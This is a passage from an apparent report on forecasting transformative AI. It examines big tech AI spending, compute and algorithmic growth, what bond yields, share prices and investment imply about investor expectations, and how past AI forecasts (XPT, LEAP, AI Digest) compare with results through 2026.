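
| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
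| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In February, when the total stood at about $650 billion, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) described the boom as unparalleled this century. In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, which was 84% more than a year earlier. It was also 84% of their total for all of 2024, so their annual spending has nearly tripled in two years.

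An increase of 84% a year is 0.26 powers of ten, slower than the 2.4-fold annual rise in the cost of the largest training runs (0.38 powers of ten). The largest run can outpace total spending only by taking a growing share of it. There is probably still room for that, because companies also use their chips for experiments and to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including perhaps $400 million on the training run for its largest model. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest run's share of the world's AI computing could rise by another 3 to 4 powers of ten, and that room for 1 or 2 would remain by 2030. The largest run could therefore keep growing for a few years after total spending stops growing.

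Operations per dollar have improved roughly as Cotra expected, by about 30% a year. Higher spending, cheaper operations and longer training runs together increase the physical computing power of the largest run about 3.6-fold a year (0.56 powers of ten). Algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year (0.48 powers of ten), according to an Epoch AI estimate that Astral Codex Ten reports. This is the least certain input, because measured progress varies widely with the difficulty of the test task, and Kwa's figure is fivefold. Growth in computing power and efficiency together would close a gap of 6 powers of ten in 5.8 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, or 4.8 years if it grows fivefold.

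Physical limits are already holding back spending. Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Power is also a constraint. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion, including its chips. If the four companies spent all of this year's money on such centres, they would add about 15 gigawatts of demand, or about 3% of average US electricity use. Chip supply is also slow to grow because factories take years to build. This is one reason Davidson expects total spending on AI computing to double only every three years or so, even after investors recognise AI's potential.

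Finance may be the first limit to matter. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that five companies, the four above and Oracle, spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment in their latest quarter than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter a year ago but were short by $45.2 billion this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language article that cites the Financial Times.

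The companies have been borrowing to fill the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026 and that Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow another $400 billion in 2027. It also quotes a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be an increase of about 60%, slower than this year's. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

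### If spending slows

The invented example assumed that operations would keep getting cheaper and algorithms would keep improving at the same pace after spending stopped growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. If experiments limit algorithmic progress, slower growth in computing power also slows that progress. The length of tasks that AI can do would then grow in proportion to computing power, so halving the growth of computing power would halve the growth in task length.

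In the invented example, suppose that the 0.55 of annual growth not due to spending consists of 0.15 from cheaper operations and 0.40 from algorithms. Computing power then grows by 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 a year, and algorithms grow two-thirds as fast. If spending stops growing, computing power grows by only 0.15 a year and algorithms, still two-thirds as fast, by 0.10. Total growth falls from 1.0 to 0.25, the median wait rises to 24 years instead of 11, and the chance of arrival within four years drops to about 5%.

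Whitfill and colleagues applied the idea to OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on computing, in which growth slows from about 2028. They estimated that AI able to complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the progress toward that higher standard happens after growth slows.

They tested part of the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. Task length rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, although the trend flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't regard the evidence as decisive. The theory also assumes that automated researchers can't make up for scarce computing power, so it is best suited to the years before AI does most of the research.

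### Is the requirement just a guess?

Cotra's anchors span 13 powers of ten, and she chose their weights by judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, called forecasting from biology "the trick that never works". Scott Alexander reviews the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Yudkowsky's central objection is that a machine may use computation so differently from a brain that the amount a brain uses is no guide to the amount the machine needs.

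This is a strong objection to any single anchor. Spreading the probability widely partly answers it, and so does faster growth, because an error in the requirement now shifts the forecast by less time. At Cotra's growth rate of 0.4 powers of ten a year, a requirement ten times too low made the forecast 2.5 years too early, compared with one year at a rate of 1.0. If spending stops growing, each power of ten takes two to four years, so the same error would make the forecast two to four years too early.

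The AI Futures Model ties its forecast to a measurable quantity, the length of software tasks AI can complete, but the forecasters still have to guess what task length corresponds to replacing a coding team. The requirement is also easier to pin down because an automated coder is a narrower event than transformative AI.

### Is computing power the bottleneck?

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky takes seriously the worry that spending on chips may not be enough. Training a system also takes researchers, experiments and some way of giving it a huge number of attempts at the task. Providing those attempts is easy for predicting the next word and very hard for running a laboratory or a company. Lifland moved his forecast to a later date partly because a shortage of suitable data could slow progress, and his model assumes that data improves as fast as algorithms do.

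Epoch AI replies, in its summary of Cotra's work, that many of the methods behind modern AI had existed for decades and succeeded only when researchers got enough computing power to run them. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* goes further and treats the availability of useful computing power as the most important influence on progress. It gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. Karnofsky adds that money attracts talented people, who can work on whatever obstacle remains.

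Historical data can't separate the contribution of researchers from that of computing power, because spending, computing power and the number of researchers all rose together. Whitfill and colleagues show that their formula gives the same result if researchers contribute to progress, as long as the number of researchers grows at a similar rate to computing power. A model fitted to the past decade would therefore fit equally well if researchers had produced much of the progress, but its forecasts would be wrong if companies kept buying chips and stopped hiring, or the reverse.

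Limits on how much research can happen in parallel could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated the work, according to a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers are available.

### Can spending outgrow the economy?

The four largest spenders' capital spending is already about 0.6% of world output, and Bank of America's estimate for 2027 would take it to about 1%. Spending on that scale cannot grow by 60–80% a year for long. Spending on the largest training run can grow for longer. If its cost keeps rising 2.4-fold a year from about $0.9 billion in 2026, it would reach 1% of US output, the ceiling that Cotra used, in about 2033, and 1% of world output, the ceiling that Davidson used, in about 2035.

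In the invented example, seven more years of full growth give a 63% chance of arrival by the end of 2033. If spending then stops growing, the forecaster's 90% date moves from late 2036 to early 2039, or to about 2045 if algorithmic progress also slows. The median does not change, because it falls before the end of 2033. But someone who thinks the gap is 9 or 10 powers of ten should expect to wait about four to five and a half years after the boom, or 8 to 12 years if algorithmic progress also slows.

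The ceilings are guesses too. Cotra based hers on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, and investors and governments need not stop at 1%. Davidson's model also allows the economy to grow faster as AI automates more work, so 1% of it buys more. The AI Futures forecasters describe an extreme version of this idea. In late 2025, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters admit there is "something silly" about this, as every earlier fast-growing technology industry has levelled off, but they give the extrapolation some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work.

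## Reading expectations from interest rates, share prices and capital spending

Interest rates, share prices and capital spending reflect what investors expect, so a forecaster can learn from them without running a survey. But they are hard to turn into an arrival date because they also depend on profits, taxes, government borrowing and other factors.

### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

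The cleanest argument concerns government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be ten times as rich in 20 years has little reason to go without today, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If many people save less and borrow more, lenders can charge more. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

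real interest rate = time preference + aversion to uneven consumption × growth.

Time preference is how much people prefer having something now to having it later, and a risk of extinction adds to it. Aversion to uneven consumption is how much they dislike being poor in one period and rich in another. Growth means growth in consumption per person.

If time preference is 1% and risk aversion is 1, the real interest rate is 3% at 2% growth and 31% at 30% growth. If everyone knew that transformative AI would raise growth from 2% to 30% ten years from now, a 30-year bond would cover ten years at 3% and 20 years at 31%, so its yield would be the average over those years, 21.7%. If the boom is uncertain, the bond's price is the average of its prices with and without the boom, weighted by their probabilities.

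| Chance of the boom | Price today of $1,000 due in 30 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | $407 | 3% |
| 10% | $366 | 3.35% |
| 50% | $204 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $42 | 10.6% |
| Certain | $1.50 | 21.7% |

The 30-year bond is worth about $407 if there is no boom and almost nothing if there is, so its price is roughly $407 multiplied by the chance of no boom. A 10% chance of a boom lowers the price by about 10%, which adds only about a third of a percentage point to the annual yield. Nobody has seen real yields of 20% in a modern rich country, so bond prices can rule out that investors are nearly certain of a boom. They give little indication of whether investors see a 5% chance or a 15% chance.

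To infer the probability from the yield, a forecaster also has to know what the yield would be without AI. An observed yield of 3% implies no chance of the boom if the yield without AI would be 3%, but a 14% chance if it would be 2.5%. It is also hard to infer the date from the yield. A 10% chance of the boom gives a yield of 3.35% if the boom would start in ten years and 3.26% if it would start in 25.

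The example also assumes explosive growth. Suppose instead that AGI is certain to arrive in ten years but raises growth only from 2% to 4%, which is closer to what economists told Karger and colleagues. The 30-year yield would then be 4.3%. A 10% chance of the same event would raise the yield only about 0.1 points above its level without AGI. Investors could therefore expect AGI early and still accept low yields if they agree with the economists about its effects.

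In the forum post where they first made the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They wrote that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The arithmetic is also consistent with investors giving it a modest probability, too small to detect from yields.

### Does the rule hold?

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using forecasts for 89 countries and, where they could, bonds whose payments rise with inflation. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by one percentage point, real yields on these bonds rose by about 0.56 points on average. That is about half the effect in the example, but the result hardly changes when the probability of the boom is modest. With an aversion of 0.56, a 10% chance of the boom still adds about a third of a point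 to the yield.

However, changes in expected growth explained only 1–10% of the changes in real interest rates. Studies of individuals support the argument that people save less when they expect to die sooner. For example, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

The rule may not hold if people are unsure how AI will affect them, because they may save more as a precaution. This lowers the interest rate by half the variance of growth times the square of risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in growth lowers the rate by half a percentage point, and one of 20 points lowers it by two. A small chance of explosive growth combined with a small chance of ruin could therefore leave the rate unchanged.

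Growth might also fail to reduce the value of extra money. If AI creates treatments or pleasures that people can't buy today, they may want to save for them. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that "economic growth" is not really one thing, so its effect on saving depends on the kind of growth. People who care only about being richer than their neighbours would have no reason to save less if everyone became rich together. The prospect of extinction would still give people a reason to spend now.

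### What bond yields did when companies released new models

A forecaster who doesn't know what bond yields would be without AI can look at how they change instead. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measured US government bond yields around the dates when AI companies released major models. The original study covered 15 dates, according to MIT Sloan. A revised version from July 2026 covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

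Yields fell and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release, with an average decline of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. (MIT Sloan's article wrongly says that bond prices fell; prices rise when yields fall.) To see whether chance could explain the result, Andrews and Farboodi measured yields around randomly chosen dates, repeating the draw 5,000 times and keeping the number of dates in each year the same. After a correction for testing many maturities, the probability of a result at least this extreme was about 4% within 15 trading days of a release and 13% within 30.

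The pattern is clearer when the releases are split by how forecasters reacted. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier. They neither fell significantly nor rose around the 13 where it moved later, perhaps because those releases were still mildly good news. The average probability on another Metaculus question, about human-level AI before 2040, rose slightly around those 13 too.

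One weakness in the evidence is that yields began to fall 10–15 trading days before the releases, perhaps because early testers leaked news, or perhaps because something else was moving the market. When Andrews and Farboodi drop any two or three releases, the result keeps its direction, but for some combinations it is no longer statistically significant. Thirty falls of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three percentage points, although the periods overlap. Yet long-term yields had reached multiyear highs by September 2026, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), so if the effect is real and lasting, other forces must have more than offset it.

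### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The fall is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if investors heard good news about growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculated what would explain it, using a simple model in which one typical investor owns everything. Each release would have had to lower expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or 1.5 points over all 30 releases. Alternatively, each could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress persuaded investors of either, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

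Safe interest rates could fall even if investors expect AI to raise growth, because the people who buy safe bonds may not be the people who gain from AI. In Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), Caleb Maresca describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen when wealth shifts towards people who own risky assets, while bondholders expect to become poorer and so want to save.

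A year earlier, the same economist had reached almost the opposite result. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumed that the capital people own when transformative AI arrives determines how much AI labour they control afterwards. People therefore compete for capital, and borrowers have to offer high rates to persuade them to hold bonds instead. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. Whether the same technology raises or lowers interest rates therefore depends on the assumption about who will own AI.

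Another explanation for falling yields is that investors expect faster growth to make US debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than government spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors took full account of it, lower yields by about 0.7 points. In their own study of 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 points over 15 days. If the effect is proportional, investors would have had to raise their growth forecast by only about 0.013 points to produce that fall. A similar fall in yields can therefore mean that investors expect either less growth or more.

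Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that the cost of insuring against a US government default fell around the releases, which counts against the fiscal explanation. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the bond manager PIMCO, estimates that about half the fall in yields came from the term premium, the extra yield investors demand for lending over a long period. That half reflects investors' attitudes to risk rather than their expectations of future interest rates.

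The type of release may also matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that yields fell after companies released models that they keep on their own servers but rose after releases that anyone could download. Averaging the two kinds of release may therefore show little effect. Even if investors are reacting to AI, nobody has yet shown how to use the size of the reaction to work out how much the expected arrival date of transformative AI has changed.

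### What share prices can add

Chow and colleagues consider shares in AI companies harder to read than bonds, although the shares look like a more direct bet. The shares would be worth nothing if AI killed everyone, so their price averages a boom with a catastrophe. A government might also nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or tax away its profits. Some leading developers were also private, but this problem has become less serious since SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic followed in November.

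The other difficulty is that faster growth raises interest rates as well as profits. If a company's profits grow at a constant rate forever,

share price = next year's profit / (required return − growth).

With a required return of 9% and growth of 5%, a share costs 25 times next year's profit. Suppose AI raises growth to 7% for both the company and the economy. If aversion to uneven consumption is 1, the required return rises to 11% and the price is still 25 times profit. If it is 2, the required return rises to 13% and the price falls to about 17 times profit. Good news about AI could therefore lower the average share price, even though it raises the prices of companies that gain more than the rest.

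Andrews and Farboodi looked at the US stock market as a whole and at shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. Neither moved consistently around the model releases, except on a few days early in the period.

### What capital spending implies

Capital spending is better evidence of what companies believe, because a company can't sell a half-built data centre as easily as a share. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the spending of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and the companies' forecasts and analysts' estimates imply about $755 billion in 2026. That would be about 2.4% of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5% for telecommunications spending in the late 1990s.

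About $600 billion of the 2026 total is above the 2022 level. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10% a year, a rough calculation is that the companies need about $158 billion a year after running costs to justify this extra spending. If those costs take half of revenue, they must sell about $320 billion of extra services a year. Wachter and Wachter estimate spending of $1,090 billion in 2027, which would require almost another $500 billion a year in sales.

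These sums are enormous for an industry whose leading AI developers had revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, but small beside the roughly $50 trillion that the world's workers earn each year (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*). Both years' spending would pay off if customers bought AI services worth 1.6% of the world's wages. Those sales would make AI one of the largest businesses ever, but they could come from good coding assistants, search engines and advertising tools, without anything like an industrial revolution.

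Wachter and Wachter use a fuller model and reach a higher estimate. They assume that companies don't knowingly invest at a loss, and calculate that the AI sector must become about 2.7 times as productive to make the 2027 spending worthwhile. That would add about five percentage points to total US growth by 2030. To cover industry forecasts, they also allow for further jumps of the same size, with a 50% chance in each of two years, which raises the added growth to as much as 58 points. But the 50% represents maximum uncertainty about those jumps and isn't inferred from the spending, so the spending supports only the lower end of the range.

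Their model also shows why an AI boom may barely raise bond yields. Long-run growth averages about 7% a year, but the uncertainty makes people save more, so the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

### What investors convinced of full automation would spend

GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, works in the opposite direction, from expectations about AI to investment. As in Davidson's computing model, better AI raises output, which pays for more investment. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes a single imaginary planner who chooses how much the world invests to maximize people's consumption over time. By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

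Potlogea and Ho report that, with the model's standard settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The reasoning is that if machines could do work worth $50 trillion a year, getting them even slightly sooner would be worth a vast sum. One option in the model makes the planner uncertain, with a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks. Another accounts for companies not capturing all the benefits of their research. Using both lowers the figure to about 15% of world output, still more than 20 times what the five companies will spend in 2026.

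Investors aren't behaving as if they were sure of full automation, but they may still believe in it. The model predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) warns against treating its results as precise predictions. The model's planner also counts everyone's gains, whereas a real company counts only its own and has to consider taxes, regulation and competitors. Real investors may also doubt that factories could supply enough chips. Potlogea and Ho think the gap between modelled and actual investment is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they can't say which of these causes explains it.

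### Why companies might spend without expecting transformative AI

Companies may also be spending to protect their existing profits. Suppose a company earns $100 billion a year from search or cloud services and its owners want a 10% return, which makes the business worth about $1 trillion. If there is a 20% chance that a rival with better AI would take half of that business, the company can justify spending up to $100 billion to prevent the loss, even if AI adds nothing to the industry's total profits. Its rivals can reason the same way, so they may all spend heavily on a technology that none of them expects to transform the economy.

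Some of the spending also reflects the beliefs of technologists rather than independent investors. Amazon is building partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to use seven gigawatts of its chips, and Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on those commitments. Treating a survey of the two developers' staff and Amazon's spending as separate evidence would therefore count some of the same optimism twice.

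### The autumn 2026 fall in AI shares

The sharp fall in share prices in the autumn of 2026 is a useful test of how much we can learn from prices. On 5 November the Nasdaq index, which includes most large technology companies, fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

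Several changes in belief could each have produced a fall of a quarter:

- Investors might expect the same profits about three years later. At a required return of 9%, a delay of that length takes about 25% off their present value.
- They might demand a higher return for the same profits at the same time. In the share-price formula, raising the required return from 9% to 10.3% lowers the price by a quarter.
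- They might think transformative AI less likely. Suppose a share costs $100 because it would be worth $400 in a transformed world, which has a 10% chance, and about $67 otherwise. If the chance falls to 2.5%, the price falls to $75.
- They might think that ordinary AI products will earn less. In the same example, the price also falls to $75 if the $67 becomes $39 and the 10% chance stays the same.

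Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) linked the fall in tech shares to worries about financing, about the returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' success in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Slower building could delay transformative AI by limiting computing power. The other two worries are mostly about who will make money.

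The supply of shares had also changed. In 2023 companies bought back $602.9 billion more in shares than they issued, but in the second quarter of 2026 they issued $612.8 billion more than they bought back, according to Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026). Investors may have sold other shares to buy into SpaceX and then Anthropic. Such sales can lower prices even if nobody has changed their mind about AI.

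Other evidence moved in the opposite direction. The largest companies raised their spending forecasts in October, and on 10 November, five days after the worst day on the market, Lifland and colleagues published earlier dates for AI that could replace human researchers. Falling share prices are compatible with earlier dates, since a technology can arrive sooner and still earn its makers less than shareholders had hoped, especially if competition pushes down prices. A fall in share prices is better evidence about future spending than about arrival dates, because it makes raising money more expensive for companies.

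### Who sets the price, and what else moves it

The interest-rate argument works only if people who expect transformative AI act on that belief, on a scale that moves one of the world's largest markets. Anthropic's staff expect very rapid change but hold a tiny share of the world's savings. Most bonds belong to pension funds, banks, governments and others who may have given the subject little thought.

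An investor who agreed with the staff could bet on higher rates by selling borrowed long-term bonds. The bet makes money once other investors agree too, which might take years. If they agree only when transformative AI arrives, the profit comes when everyone is rich or dead and has little use for it. This weakens the usual reason for trusting a market price, which is that anyone who spots a mistake can profit from correcting it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

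Tax and expropriation distort share prices and capital spending more than bond yields. An investor who was certain of transformative AI in 2035 but expected governments to take most of the profits would pay little for AI shares. Politics also affects bond yields. The fiscal explanation for falling yields depends on Congress keeping the extra tax revenue, but Kung and Paron point out that Congress cut taxes within a few years of the late-1990s surpluses.

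Yields also move for reasons unrelated to expected growth. In June 2026 US government bond yields were higher than at the start of the year, partly because companies were borrowing so much to build data centres, according to Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Someone who saw only the rise might have concluded that investors expected an AI boom.

Investors disagree about how much the borrowing matters. PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* attributes the rise in yields mainly to changed expectations of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. MSCI adds that AI companies' bonds have begun to pay higher yields relative to government debt, which makes them less of a substitute for it and should weaken the effect. If AI borrowing pushes yields up while news of better models pushes them down, the net change is weak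 evidence about either effect, and a forecaster would have to estimate both before attributing the rest of the change to expected growth.

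## Scoring past forecasts against events

We can't yet check a predicted arrival date for transformative AI, whether it comes from a survey, a model or bond yields. But we can check how the same forecasters did on questions that have since been resolved. Most of them underestimated how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters did so more than experts. People who expected the wider economy to look much the same in 2026 have so far been right.

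### How to score a forecast before its event arrives

The passing of time tests a probability distribution over arrival dates directly, but only weakly. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2025 and another gave 1%. It didn't arrive, which they had given probabilities of 90% and 99%. The evidence favours the second forecaster by a ratio of 99 to 90, or 1.1, which should hardly change anyone's view of who is right about 2040.

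Organisers therefore ask the same people shorter-range questions and score the answers with a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for giving their honest probabilities. Two such rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

Participants in the XPT, the 2022 tournament, predicted when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

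| | Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| Someone who said 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The two groups have almost equally bad Brier scores, both close to the maximum penalty of 1. The logarithmic score separates them more clearly. The gap is 1.32, which means the experts gave the result 3.7 times as much probability as the other group did. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens.

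Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. If someone gives 75th-percentile figures for many quantities, about a quarter of the results should come in above those figures. Checking calibration takes many questions, because a perfectly calibrated person who makes five independent predictions at 80% will still get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time. A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without being useful, for example by giving each horse in a ten-horse race a 10% chance, which doesn't help anyone choose a bet.

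### The 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had settled. Four of them concerned what AI systems could do. One was about the Olympiad, and the other three were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text).

| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
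|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

All four results depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, so anyone who foresaw that would have done well on every row. If the four are nearly one event, the evidence favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of only two to four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would overstate this, giving a factor of about 65.

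The experts' advantage also disappeared outside AI. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Specialists may expect their own field to move fast, which makes their forecasts look better when it does. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

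Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

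### LEAP's forecasts against the results of 2026

LEAP began in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar, so its panellists already knew about language models when they made their forecasts. Todd (2026) compared several of these forecasts with what had happened by October in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd sits on the panel and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has some stake in the result, but he scores his own misses too. The table combines his results with the institute's.

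| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Median expert: 75% by the end of 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time | By the end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
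| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that AI assists | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Every forecast in the table underestimated progress, but some of the errors reveal more about the forecasters than others. The FrontierMath miss is the largest and clearest, since AI passed the experts' 2030 figure more than four years early. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030, so even most of the optimists expected slower progress than occurred.

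The programming result depends on very few problems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's write-up pointed out that the test then had a 15-problem subset, and that the four best models had each solved one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 later solved five. Each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points, so a single good model could make a reasonable forecast look badly wrong. Still, GPT-5.2 reached the experts' forecast for 2030, and Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

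For task length, the panel was probably extending the older, slower trend. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Reaching the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of December would take one doubling about every seven months, the pace METR had measured up to early 2025. The record then more than doubled before the survey closed. Todd says he made a similar mistake in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

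He also admits to misreading low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like one from 10% to 12%.

The error in the figure for work may come from the starting figure panellists saw rather than from poor foresight. Murphy and colleagues explain that panellists were shown 2% for late 2024, from an early version of a study. A later version put the figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists who said 4% were therefore forecasting that AI's share of work would double. If it actually rose from 4.1% to 5.7%, it grew by about 40%, so they overestimated the growth while underestimating the level. Forecasters who use old surveys should check what figures the organisers gave panellists before judging the panellists' foresight.

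### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasts over a single year did better. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people of where AI would stand at the end of that year, and Epoch AI later analysed the answers. Most respondents had heard about the survey through social media or a newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than a typical academic panel.

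| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
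| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right, with Cybench the main exception, but the revenue forecast was too low by nearly half. Part of the error again came from the starting figure. The $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Forecasters had in effect expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. Applying that growth to the correct figure gives about $22 billion, which is still well short because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

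Ajeya Cotra, who published an estimate based on brain-sized computation in 2020, came third in this survey. She scored her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had overestimated results on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, on which OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered. She had also badly underestimated revenue, which she had put at about $17 billion.

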